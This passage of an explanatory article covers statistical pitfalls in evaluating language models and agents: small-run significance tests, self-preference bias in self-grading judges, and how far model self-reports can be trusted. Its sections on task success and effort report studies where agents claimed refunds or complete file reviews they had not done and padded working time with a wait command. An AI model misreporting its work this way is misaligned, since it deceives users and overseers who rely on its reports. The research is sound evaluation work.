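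With *m* runs of each model, the strongest possible result is that every run of one model beats every run of the other. Only one of the C(2*m*, *m*) ways to divide the runs between the models favours the first model that much, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/C(2*m*, *m*). This applies to a one-sided test, in which the tester says beforehand which model should win. In a two-sided test, the smallest possible p-value is twice as large.

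| Runs per model | Possible divisions | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

When two models get one run each, one has to come out ahead, so even a hundredfold difference in profit has a one-sided p-value of 0.5. Zheng and colleagues had a similar problem when they extended their experiment to five more models with three runs per condition. No single comparison could have a two-sided p-value below 0.10, so they reported only that the average effect was positive for all five. Their main experiment had eight populations that talked and five that didn't. In one of the two budget scenarios, every population that talked shifted more than every one that didn't, which gave a p-value of 1 in 1,287, or 0.0008.

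A t-test can give smaller p-values than a permutation test because it assumes the scores are normally distributed. But it has to estimate their spread from repeated runs, so it doesn't work with one run per condition either.

The remaining option is to estimate the spread from earlier experiments. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used the published results of ten earlier agents to predict, to within 3%, how much less stable a typical agent's score would become when its tasks came from as few as two repositories. But individual agents differed considerably, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns against using the spread from another model or set of tasks. A new simulation may have no comparable earlier runs.

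### How many runs are enough?

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs per condition needed for 80% power at the 5% level. If runs have a standard deviation of *σ* and the tester wants to detect a difference of *Δ*, the number is

*n* = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × *σ* / *Δ*]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and they add up to 2.8. To detect a difference of 2 points when the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the formula gives 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² = 8.8, which rounds up to nine runs of each agent. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs of each, and a 5-point difference takes two. The formula assumes the tester already knows the standard deviation. Estimating it from the same runs raises the requirement from nine runs to about ten.

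With one run of each agent and a known standard deviation of 1.5 points, a test would detect a real difference of 2 points only about 16% of the time. A significant result would also make the difference look at least twice as large as it is, because only an observed gap of more than 4 points would be significant.

These calculations apply to a fixed set of tasks. Nine runs can establish that one agent is better on those 500 tasks, but showing that it is better on similar tasks also requires accounting for the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which extra runs don't reduce.

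When a simulation's spread is unknown, the difference is easier to express in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes 16 runs per condition, and detecting a difference of two takes four. That many runs is practical for simulations that need less compute. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated online forum 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, because it could not have measured the uncertainty from single runs.

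### What a p-value does not show

Researchers often misuse significance tests, so faulting an evaluation for lacking one may seem odd. *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (Retraction Watch, 2016) lists six principles on the subject that the American Statistical Association issued that year. A p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, the probability that chance alone produced the data, or the size or importance of an effect. On a test with 100,000 tasks, a half-point gap between two agents would usually be statistically significant, though it might be too small to matter in practice.

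A large p-value doesn't show that two agents are equal, either. In the example where A alone solved 48 tasks and B alone solved 63, the p-value was 0.18 and the 95% interval for B's advantage ran from −1 to 7 points. The interval shows that the data fit a slight disadvantage for B, no difference or a large advantage, whereas "not significant" could easily suggest that the agents performed the same.

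A significant result may also depend on details of the setup that researchers never varied. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. They ran each condition 30 times and counted each run as one observation. Reformatting the description of a player's character changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 points (p < 0.001) but another model's by only 1 point. A researcher who used only one format could have obtained a tiny p-value for a finding that depended on that format. P-values are also misleading when researchers test many metrics and report only the best.

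In 2019, an editorial in one of the ASA's journals recommended dropping the phrase "statistically significant" and the 0.05 threshold. An ASA task force responded that p-values and significance tests remain important tools when properly applied and interpreted. Confidence intervals are still the better way to present most results, because they show both the size of a difference and its uncertainty. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies on how people read statistics, finds that readers make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, although many are too confident that an interval contains the true value. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments.

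Reporting intervals instead of p-values still requires repeated runs. An interval for the difference between two models in a simulation depends on how much each model's results vary from run to run, and one run per model gives no information about that.

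## What goes wrong when a model grades its own output?

Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck, but a model that grades its own work can make the same mistake in every run. To see why this matters, it helps to split a score into four parts. If judge *j* grades the work of model *m*, then

score = *Q*(*m*) + *a*(*j*) + *b*(*j*, *m*) + *e*

*Q*(*m*) is the quality of the work, as an accurate grader would score it. The judge's general severity, *a*(*j*), raises or lowers every score it gives. The term *b*(*j*, *m*) is any further bias for or against model *m*. When a model judges itself, this term is self-preference bias, its tendency to score its own output higher than the quality warrants. The noise, *e*, covers luck in both the run and the grading.

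If models A and B each grade themselves, the difference between their scores is

[*Q*(A) − *Q*(B)] + [*a*(A) − *a*(B)] + [*b*(A, A) − *b*(B, B)] + noise

When models A and B each grade their own output, the gap between their scores combines the difference in the quality of their work with the difference in how they grade. Only the difference in quality shows which model did better work. Using one judge for both models removes the difference in grading between judges, but if that judge is A or B, its preference for its own output remains.

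More runs shrink only the noise. Suppose A is better by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, but severity and self-preference together give B an advantage of 0.5 points. B will then lead by 0.3 points on average. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point per run, the chance of getting the ranking wrong rises with the number of runs:

| Runs per model | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that B, the worse model, comes out ahead |
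|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 58% |
| 25 | 0.28 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 98% |
| 400 | 0.07 | More than 99.9% |

With 400 runs of each model, the tester would typically get a p-value of about 0.00002 for the wrong ranking.

### Separating self-preference from quality

A good model should score its own work above other models' work, so a high self-score doesn't by itself show self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also usually ranked them first. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competing answers, but the other judges ranked them even lower.

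*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious measure of a judge's bias towards its own model family can be badly misleading. The researchers compared four families of open-weight models, and no judge saw its own output, only that of a sibling model. By that measure, Qwen favoured its family by 16 percentage points and Yi didn't favour its family at all, but these figures mostly reflected how good each family's answers were. When the researchers instead held the answers fixed and changed the judge, both families had a bias of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

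Where ground truth exists, researchers can count a judge's errors directly. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or a piece of code passes a unit test. They measured how often each judge wrongly marked failed criteria as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own output by the average rate for unrelated models' output. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

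On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5's ratio was 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. It rarely passed incorrect code, but did so far more often when the code was its own. This may be because a strong model makes subtler mistakes, which are harder to catch. When Pombal and colleagues compared outputs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. Subtler mistakes may therefore explain part of the original figure, but probably not all of it. The largest Qwen 3 model they tested had a ratio of 0.83, so not every model favors its own output.

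Where there is no ground truth, researchers can use other judges as a reference. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model chooses between its own answer and another model's, and three unrelated models vote on the same pair. If *δ* is the difference in quality, *b* is the judge's bias and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability, the researchers' measure is

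DBG score = average of [*σ*(*δ* + *b*) − *σ*(*δ*)]

The first term is how often the judge picks its own answer, and the second is how often the reference judges pick it. In one comparison with a Llama model, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, and the Llama model preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The reference judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own answers, although the first two figures alone would suggest a slight bias toward them. The method depends on the reference judges being right, and they agreed with people 74% of the time on 100 pairs that people also judged.

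### Measuring it with the other contestants

Often the only other judges are models that are also being tested. In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), nine models each worked on 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific research platform. Two of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol (an older model than the GPT-6.1 Sol in the lamp-building task) and Grok 4.5, also graded every result from 0 to 10, as did Qwen3.8 Max. The judges did not know which model had produced each result.

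The four-part model of a score shows how to isolate their self-preference. Subtract a judge's average score for the other contestants from its average score for itself. Its severity cancels, leaving the difference in quality plus its self-preference. The same subtraction with the other judges' scores leaves only the difference in quality, if those judges are unbiased. Therefore

self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's score for others) − (peers' score for the judge − peers' score for others)

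Sol's excess is (7.90 − 5.06) − (8.10 − 6.09) = +0.83, and Grok's is (7.26 − 6.11) − (6.80 − 5.76) = +0.11. Sol's excess is about twice the 0.42-point gap between first and second place.

| Contestant | Score from GPT-5.6 Sol | Score from Grok 4.5 | Score from Qwen3.8 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 8.01 | 8.20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.40 | 8.15 | 8.29 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.15 | 7.26 | 7.46 |

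Sol scored itself lower than the other two judges did, but it was much stricter with nearly every other model, especially Claude Opus 5, its closest rival. As a result, Sol came first when the three judges' scores were averaged, even though both of the other judges put Claude first. Someone who looked only at Sol's score for itself might not have noticed this effect.

This comparison also shows that a confidence interval can miss a bias. The 95% interval for Sol's 0.42-point lead, 0.20 to 0.64, excludes zero, but it accounts only for the choice of tasks. Adding tasks would have narrowed it around the same figure. The opposite ranking is also uncertain, because Claude led by only 0.14 points with one judge and 0.09 with the other, each model attempted each task once, and no person graded the results. Brueckner and colleagues treat first place as unresolved.

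Sol's strictness also varied across the other models, although the +0.83 depends on it being constant. Its scores for them were between 0.37 and 1.82 points below those of the other two judges. The gaps were small for the weakest models, partly because their scores were already near the bottom of the scale. If the calculation uses only the four models from other companies that scored well above the bottom, the excess Sol gave itself rises to about 1.3 points. On the same basis, Sol gave GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, an extra 1.1 points. Part of either figure could reflect a real disagreement about what good work looks like, since the only standard here is the other two judges' scores.

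### How large is the effect?

In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

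The bias didn't depend on the grading instructions. It was 1.26 places when the judges ranked a sample of 100 answer sets with no criteria. In a separate test on 200 questions, showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

Comparing ranks also revealed a self-preference that raw scores would have hidden. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but it graded so strictly overall that it still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. The main limitation is that each model answered each question only once and each judge graded each set only once, so the intervals don't include run-to-run variance. Physicians also haven't finished checking the answers.

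Pombal and colleagues found large differences in how models score their own answers on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria that are often subjective. They compared each judge with the majority vote of five judges from different families, after correcting for the judge's general severity. Gemma 3 4B overestimated its own score by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by 4.6. The Llama family showed no strong effect: Llama 4 Maverick underestimated itself by 0.2 points, and both Llama models wrongly passed their own answers less often than those of unrelated models. The majority vote included a member of every family under test, so it may have shared some of the bias and made these figures too low.

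A tester therefore can't correct a self-awarded score by subtracting a standard amount. The right amount would depend on the model, the task and the scale, and measuring it requires outside judges, which a self-scored evaluation lacks.

### Do models really favour themselves?

Much of this research goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which proposed that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, chose the better of two summaries and, separately, guessed which one they had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognise their own writing. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks followed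 the same trend. The researchers acknowledged that this correlation could not establish that recognition caused the preference.

A model may favor its own output even without recognizing it. A comment on the forum summary of *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* points out that judging an answer partly means answering the question again and comparing the results. Two copies of a model are more likely to agree than two different models are, so a copy will approve more of the answers. Familiar wording may also contribute to the bias. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to text from their own model family. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family bias by 61%, although this statistical association doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias.

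Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, make the best case that researchers have overstated self-preference. Suppose a judge has failed a maths problem and must choose between its own wrong answer and another model's correct one. It may pick the wrong answer simply because it can't solve the problem, regardless of who wrote it. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. If *s*(*x*) is the probability that the judge prefers answer *x* to the correct one, then

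self-preference = average of [*s*(own wrong answer) − *s*(another model's wrong answer)]

Over 37,448 comparisons, the judges' general difficulty in telling good answers from bad accounted for an average of 89.6% of what earlier methods would have counted as self-preference.

This control changes which models look biased. In AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own inferior answers a 49.8% chance of being better, but it gave other models' inferior answers the same chance because it was close to guessing. The much larger Qwen2.5-32B gave its own inferior answers only a 22.3% chance, but that was 11.9 points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Guessing may explain much of Chen and colleagues' finding that small models were the most biased. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news-summary experiment with this control, GPT-4 preferred its own inferior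 summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries.

To remove the influence of writing style, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rate the selections without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge severity, the average self-preference was 0.003 points without two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, and 0.18 with them.

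These results don't contradict the medical study. A judge that guessed would tend to move every answer towards the middle of the ranking. This might explain why Qwen 3.8 27B gave its own answers a small advantage, since the other judges ranked them near the bottom. Guessing alone can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other judges already ranked Sol's answers close to the middle, at about 4.7 out of eight on average, while Sol ranked them at about 1.7. Sol may have recognised its own style or applied the same standards when writing and judging.

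If a model marks its own wrong answer as correct, the score is too high whether the model favoured itself or couldn't detect the mistake. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Using another judge may remove self-preference, but if it is no better at the task, it will miss many of the same mistakes.

Telling a model that the work is its own can add a further bias. Chae and colleagues found that the label "your own selection" raised scores by 0.43 points compared with "another language model", regardless of who had made the selection.

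### Which remedies work?

Checkable criteria help most when something other than a model checks them. Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference when judges checked criteria than when they chose the better of two outputs. But some bias remained even for criteria as simple as "no commas", and for code it was often large. In both cases, a program could have checked the criteria, which would have removed the judge's bias. The criteria could still miss something important, or the tests could be faulty, as they were for some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

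A judge from another family removes direct self-preference, and using the same judge for every model keeps its general severity from affecting the comparison. The extra points that Sol gave Luna suggest that a different model from the same family is not enough. An outside judge can still favour some models and may reward features that have little to do with quality. In the medical study, answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after Ansari and colleagues accounted for which model had written them. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because longer answers can contain more useful detail.

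A mixed panel reduces the effect of each judge's bias. If one of three judges overrates its own output by 0.83 points, the panel's average still overrates that output by about 0.28. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. The improvement came mainly from including accurate judges and less from the variety of families. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of the outcomes relative to a panel that represented four families equally.

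Dropping each model's score for itself can make the ranking worse. In *K-Bench*, this would leave Sol with an average of 8.11 from two lenient judges, while Claude Opus 5's average of 7.61 would still include a strict score from Sol. Sol's lead would grow from 0.42 to 0.50 points. Removing Sol from the panel for everyone puts Claude ahead, 8.22 to 8.11. Brueckner and colleagues recommend keeping the models being evaluated off the panel or adding enough neutral judges to outweigh them.

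Averaging ratings from several models does not remove a bias that all of them share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared ratings of how wordy models were with the length of their responses. The correlation was 0.87 for AI judges and 0.44 for people, so the AI judges may have been measuring length more than wordiness. Adding more such judges would have made their agreement look more convincing without correcting the error, which was found only because people had rated the same responses.

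## How far can a model's reports about itself serve as measurements?

When a model grades its own work, other people and models can examine the same work. But models also report how sure they are of an answer, whether they finished a task, how long they worked and what they are like, and each kind of report needs its own check.

| What the model reports | What could check the report |
|---|---|
| Confidence in an answer | How often its answers are right at each level of confidence |
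| Success at a task | A unit test, a database or a log of its actions |
| Time or effort spent | A clock outside the model's control, or a log of its actions |
| Traits or internal states | Its behaviour, for a trait such as warmth; there is no agreed test of whether a model feels anything |

### Confidence in an answer

A model's confidence is calibrated if its answers are right as often as the stated figure implies, for example 80% of the time when it says 80%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts *N* answers into bins by confidence, with *n* answers in each bin, and calculates

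ECE = sum over bins of (*n* / *N*) × |share of correct answers − average confidence|

If a model says 90% for every answer and 70% of them are right, its ECE is 20 points.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It first measured each model's confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters. The average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 6 points before post-training to 22 points after, although the models answered more questions correctly.

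They then asked the assistants to state their confidence in a given answer as a percentage. The same answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. Confidence averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, and the gap ranged from 1.5 points for the largest Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model. The researchers tested all four options for every question, so the model would not have chosen many of these answers itself.

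Stated confidence can still be useful. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that it was informative in both models tested. Agreement among repeated answers was a poor substitute, because separate attempts often repeated the same error.

### Testing self-knowledge through choices

A model might state a plausible confidence without using any information about its own knowledge. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore tested models through their choices, as psychologists do with animals. In his Delegate Game, a model first takes a test and then sees how well a teammate did on similar questions. For each question from the test, the model then either answers it or passes it to the teammate. The goal is to get as many correct answers as possible between them, so a model that can predict its own errors should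 give the teammate the questions it would get wrong.

Ackerman calculated the correlation between whether a model chose to answer a question in the game and whether it had answered that question correctly in the test. He controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, because a model could use those without self-knowledge. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest correlation was 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the remaining variation in the choices. Many of the correlations were statistically significant, and newer models tended to do better. The newest model in the study dates from August 2025, so current models may score higher.

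The correlation is low partly because it was measured against correctness, and a model can be sincerely confident and wrong. When Ackerman instead used how evenly the model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers, the highest correlation was nearly 0.5.

A model's choices also depend on more than its confidence. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. Treating a model's delegation rate as its level of confidence would therefore confuse uncertainty with a general tendency to defer or not.

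### Success at a task

Advani also compared agents' claims with outcomes in tau2-bench, a customer service simulation. In 616 of 1,730 failed conversations (36%), the agent claimed in its last message to have done something, such as issuing a refund, when it had not completed the task. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result. That check may have kept the agents accurate, though telecom tasks also differ in other ways.

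These are shares of failures, while someone reading a claim of success needs to know how often such claims are false. If *s* is the agent's success rate, *f* is the share of failures it reports as successes, and it reports every real success, then

share of claims that are false = *f*(1 − *s*) / [*f*(1 − *s*) + *s*]

In tau2-bench, *s* was 82% and *f* was 36%, so about 7% of claims would be false. If the agents had succeeded at only 25% of tasks and *f* had stayed the same, 52% would be false. The same *f* therefore makes claims much more misleading on hard tasks, which are often the ones testers most want to study.

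Current models have the same problem. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra control robot arms and checked the results using records of the physical movements. They found that agents frequently declared success even when the failure was observable.

An agent can also misreport how much of a job it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to find security flaws in a billing service. They used logs to check which files each agent had opened, counting a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews the agent claimed to have read everything, in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted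 the gap. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader, either by a false claim or by omission, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. These rates may not apply to other work, because the study had only five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably. A language model also sorted the final reports into categories, although the record of unopened files came from the logs.

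### Time and effort

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take, then timed the agents in separate runs. Forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, and most were too high.

The agents did much better when asked how long a finished task had taken, but only if they could see timestamps. On 23 tasks, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 with timestamps and 5.4 without them. The other two agents were off by a factor of about 2.6 without timestamps. Most of this error for Sol and Astra came from short exam questions. Excluding those questions, the three agents were off by factors of between 1.4 and 2.0. The agents' accurate reports of elapsed time therefore came largely from reading the log, which a tester could read directly.

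An agent's time estimates can also be accurate on average without helping much to predict how long any one task will take. In an earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 forecast an average of 99 minutes for rebuilding a program and took an average of 85. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes and took 17.5. Both models tended to guess about an hour and a half regardless of the program, and Opus looked accurate because its runs happened to take about that long.

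Even a correct time doesn't measure effort. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told agents how long to work, Astra usually ran for close to the requested time. But in 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts they could classify, it appeared to finish its work and then ran a command to wait.

### Traits and internal states

Psychologists call a questionnaire reliable if it gives consistent scores, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) presents a 48-item questionnaire for language models that is reliable by this standard. In a first group of 41 models, scores on the original items correlated at 0.93 with scores from eight months earlier.

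The questionnaire has two scales, each running from 0 to 1. One covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions such as gaining power. The other covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. Plisiecki and colleagues gave it to 206 open-weight models and could score 183 of them, including 67 that they tested before and after post-training. The warmth score rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, and the average increase across all 67 was 0.20. The distress score rose by only 0.04 on average, because it went up for some companies' models and down for others'.

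Larger models were less likely to describe themselves as distressed, but only after post-training. The correlation between size and distress score was 0.11 before post-training and −0.42 after it. The researchers noticed this pattern during the analysis and say it needs confirming on new models. The changes in score may also partly reflect a change in answer format. Models can't follow a chat format before post-training, so the researchers restricted their answers to numbers on the scale, while the post-trained models replied in chat.

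Refusals bias the sample, because the 23 models without scores were assistants that refused too many questions. A model that refuses to discuss its own distress would probably have scored low on that scale, so leaving it out makes assistants as a group look more likely to claim distress than they are. Including models with fewer valid answers barely changed the relationship with model size, but the refused answers are still missing.

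Plisiecki and colleagues say that their results concern only how models report on themselves. In the first group, the quarter of models with the lowest distress scores averaged 0.19 on distress items when answering as themselves, but 0.47 when answering as a typical person. These models could readily produce statements of distress but mostly did not make them about themselves. A low distress score may therefore reflect training about what to say, and a high warmth score may reflect a trained persona. Neither score would show whether a model has any experiences. Reliable scores also do not necessarily predict behaviour. Plisiecki and colleagues cite *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, whose questionnaire was also reliable but largely failed to predict how models behaved in open-ended tasks.

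### Timing and wording can reverse the error

Some models overrate their own work and others underrate it, so a tester can't treat a self-report as an upper limit. In *your agents are not time aware*, an earlier account of the AgentTime project, agents rebuilt programs and scored their own results from 0 to 100, and hidden tests supplied the true scores. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were told in the original task to print a score based on their "own sense of effort", and they overrated their results by an average of 20%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were instead asked afterwards, in a separate message, how well they had done. Sol still overrated itself, but Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10%.

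Because different models answered the two questions, the reversal could come from the timing, the wording or the models. One reader suggested that asking afterwards may imply that something is wrong with the work. Adding a fixed amount to Opus 5's guesses wouldn't correct them. On one program, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed about 70%, but the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on timing in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They questioned the same models at several points. Coding agents attempted 100 difficult tasks, and a separate instance of the same model estimated the chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 27% of the time.

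| When the estimate was made | Opus 4.5's average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 58% | +31 points |
| Halfway through | 37% | +10 points |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 17% | −10 points |
| After the work was finished | 61% | +34 points |

A tester could conclude that Opus 4.5 was too confident or not confident enough, depending on when they asked. Its confidence estimates fell during the work, but by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts, so the decline was almost useless for spotting failures. The model gave its last estimate in response to a different prompt and after looking at the finished code, so timing alone may not explain the final jump.

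The wording of the question also affected the estimates. Asking Opus 4.5 to look for bugs before giving its final estimate, instead of asking whether the code was correct, lowered its estimates by 16 points for failed attempts and 8 points for successful ones. The larger drop for failed attempts suggests that looking for bugs helped it tell the two apart, although the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for both, so the new wording made it less confident but no better at recognising failures.

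### When a self-report is sound data

A self-report is sound data when the report is the behaviour under study. Smyth and colleagues wanted to know how often agents make false claims about their work, so they needed to record those claims. An agent's statement that it read every file is good evidence of what it tells users, even if it is poor evidence of what it read. Similarly, the questionnaire answers can show that post-training changes how models describe themselves.

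A self-report can also serve as a measurement if testers have calibrated it against ground truth for that model and task. Kaddour and colleagues did this for GPT-5.2-Codex, which gave its finished work an average 73% chance of success when the true rate was 35%. They used Platt scaling, which turns a reported score *x* into a probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bx*))

and chooses *a* and *b* to fit the known outcomes. This cut the ECE from 42 points to 1.

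Calibration can't add information that the reports lack. If the reports had no relation to the outcomes, the best fit would set *b* to zero and give every task the same 35% chance. The ECE would be close to zero, but the estimates would be useless for finding the failures. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates were not much more useful. Given one successful attempt and one failed attempt, the model gave the successful one the higher estimate only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

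Testers can use even unreliable claims if they check a random sample. Suppose an agent claims success in 800 of 1,000 attempts, and a tester checks 100 of those claims at random and finds that 70 are true. About 560 of the 800 claimed successes are then real, with a 95% interval of roughly 480 to 625. The tester also needs to sample the 200 attempts without a claim, since some may have succeeded. Testers would need to repeat the checks for a new model, a different kind of task or a reworded question.

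## What does independent coding add?

A log can prove that an agent sent a message, but a reader has to judge whether the message was a lie, a threat or a joke. If one person or model assigns every label, the final count depends partly on that reader's habits, and the count alone doesn't show how much. Independent coding measures this by having several readers label the same messages separately and comparing their labels.

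### From codebook to adjudication

In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) followed most of the usual procedure. The study put 60 language models through the same scripted conversations, in which a user pushes for something the model should not give. In one, the user insists that 5 × 9 is 54. In another, the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take. Parikh wanted to know whether each model held its position or gave way, and how.

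The procedure starts with a codebook, a written list of categories with definitions and rules for borderline cases. Parikh read 40 transcripts, listed 97 kinds of behaviour and grouped them into broader categories. Six language models then applied the draft codebook to every transcript. Where their labels differed from Parikh's, the definition was often ambiguous, so Parikh revised the codebook once and then froze it. The final version had one label for holding or giving way and 17 for manner, such as warning of the consequences or naming the user's feelings. Freezing the definitions before analysing the results prevents later changes that would favour the expected answer.

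The coders then label the material separately. Ideally, they don't know the hypothesis or which model produced each transcript. Parikh's model coders saw scrambled identifiers instead of model or company names. Even a harmless-looking note can influence coders. In an earlier run, the codebook included remarks on how reliable each category was, and the models avoided the categories with low reported agreement until Parikh removed the remarks.

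Parikh and two student assistants also coded 50 transcripts that contained none of the codebook's examples. Parikh had written the codebook, so the students' coding was a better test of whether other people could apply it.

Finally, the researcher calculates how well the coders agree and then settles the disputed cases, a step called adjudication. The calculation has to come first because adjudication removes the disagreements.

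### Measuring agreement

Suppose two coders each read 100 transcripts and flag 10 as deceptive, but only 5 of the flagged transcripts are the same.

| | Coder B flags it | Coder B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A flags it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A does not | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The coders agree on 90 transcripts out of 100, which sounds good. But if each had flagged 10 transcripts at random, they would have agreed on about 82, because most transcripts would have received no flag from either. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, then

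κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₑ* is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The coders achieved less than half of the possible improvement over chance agreement.

Both coders would report that 10% of the transcripts were deceptive, so comparing only their totals would show a perfect match. The rate is 5% if a transcript counts as deceptive only when both coders flag it, and 15% if one flag is enough.

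Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is. If each coder had flagged 50 transcripts and they had still disagreed on 10, raw agreement would again be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8. Researchers should therefore publish the full table of counts along with kappa.

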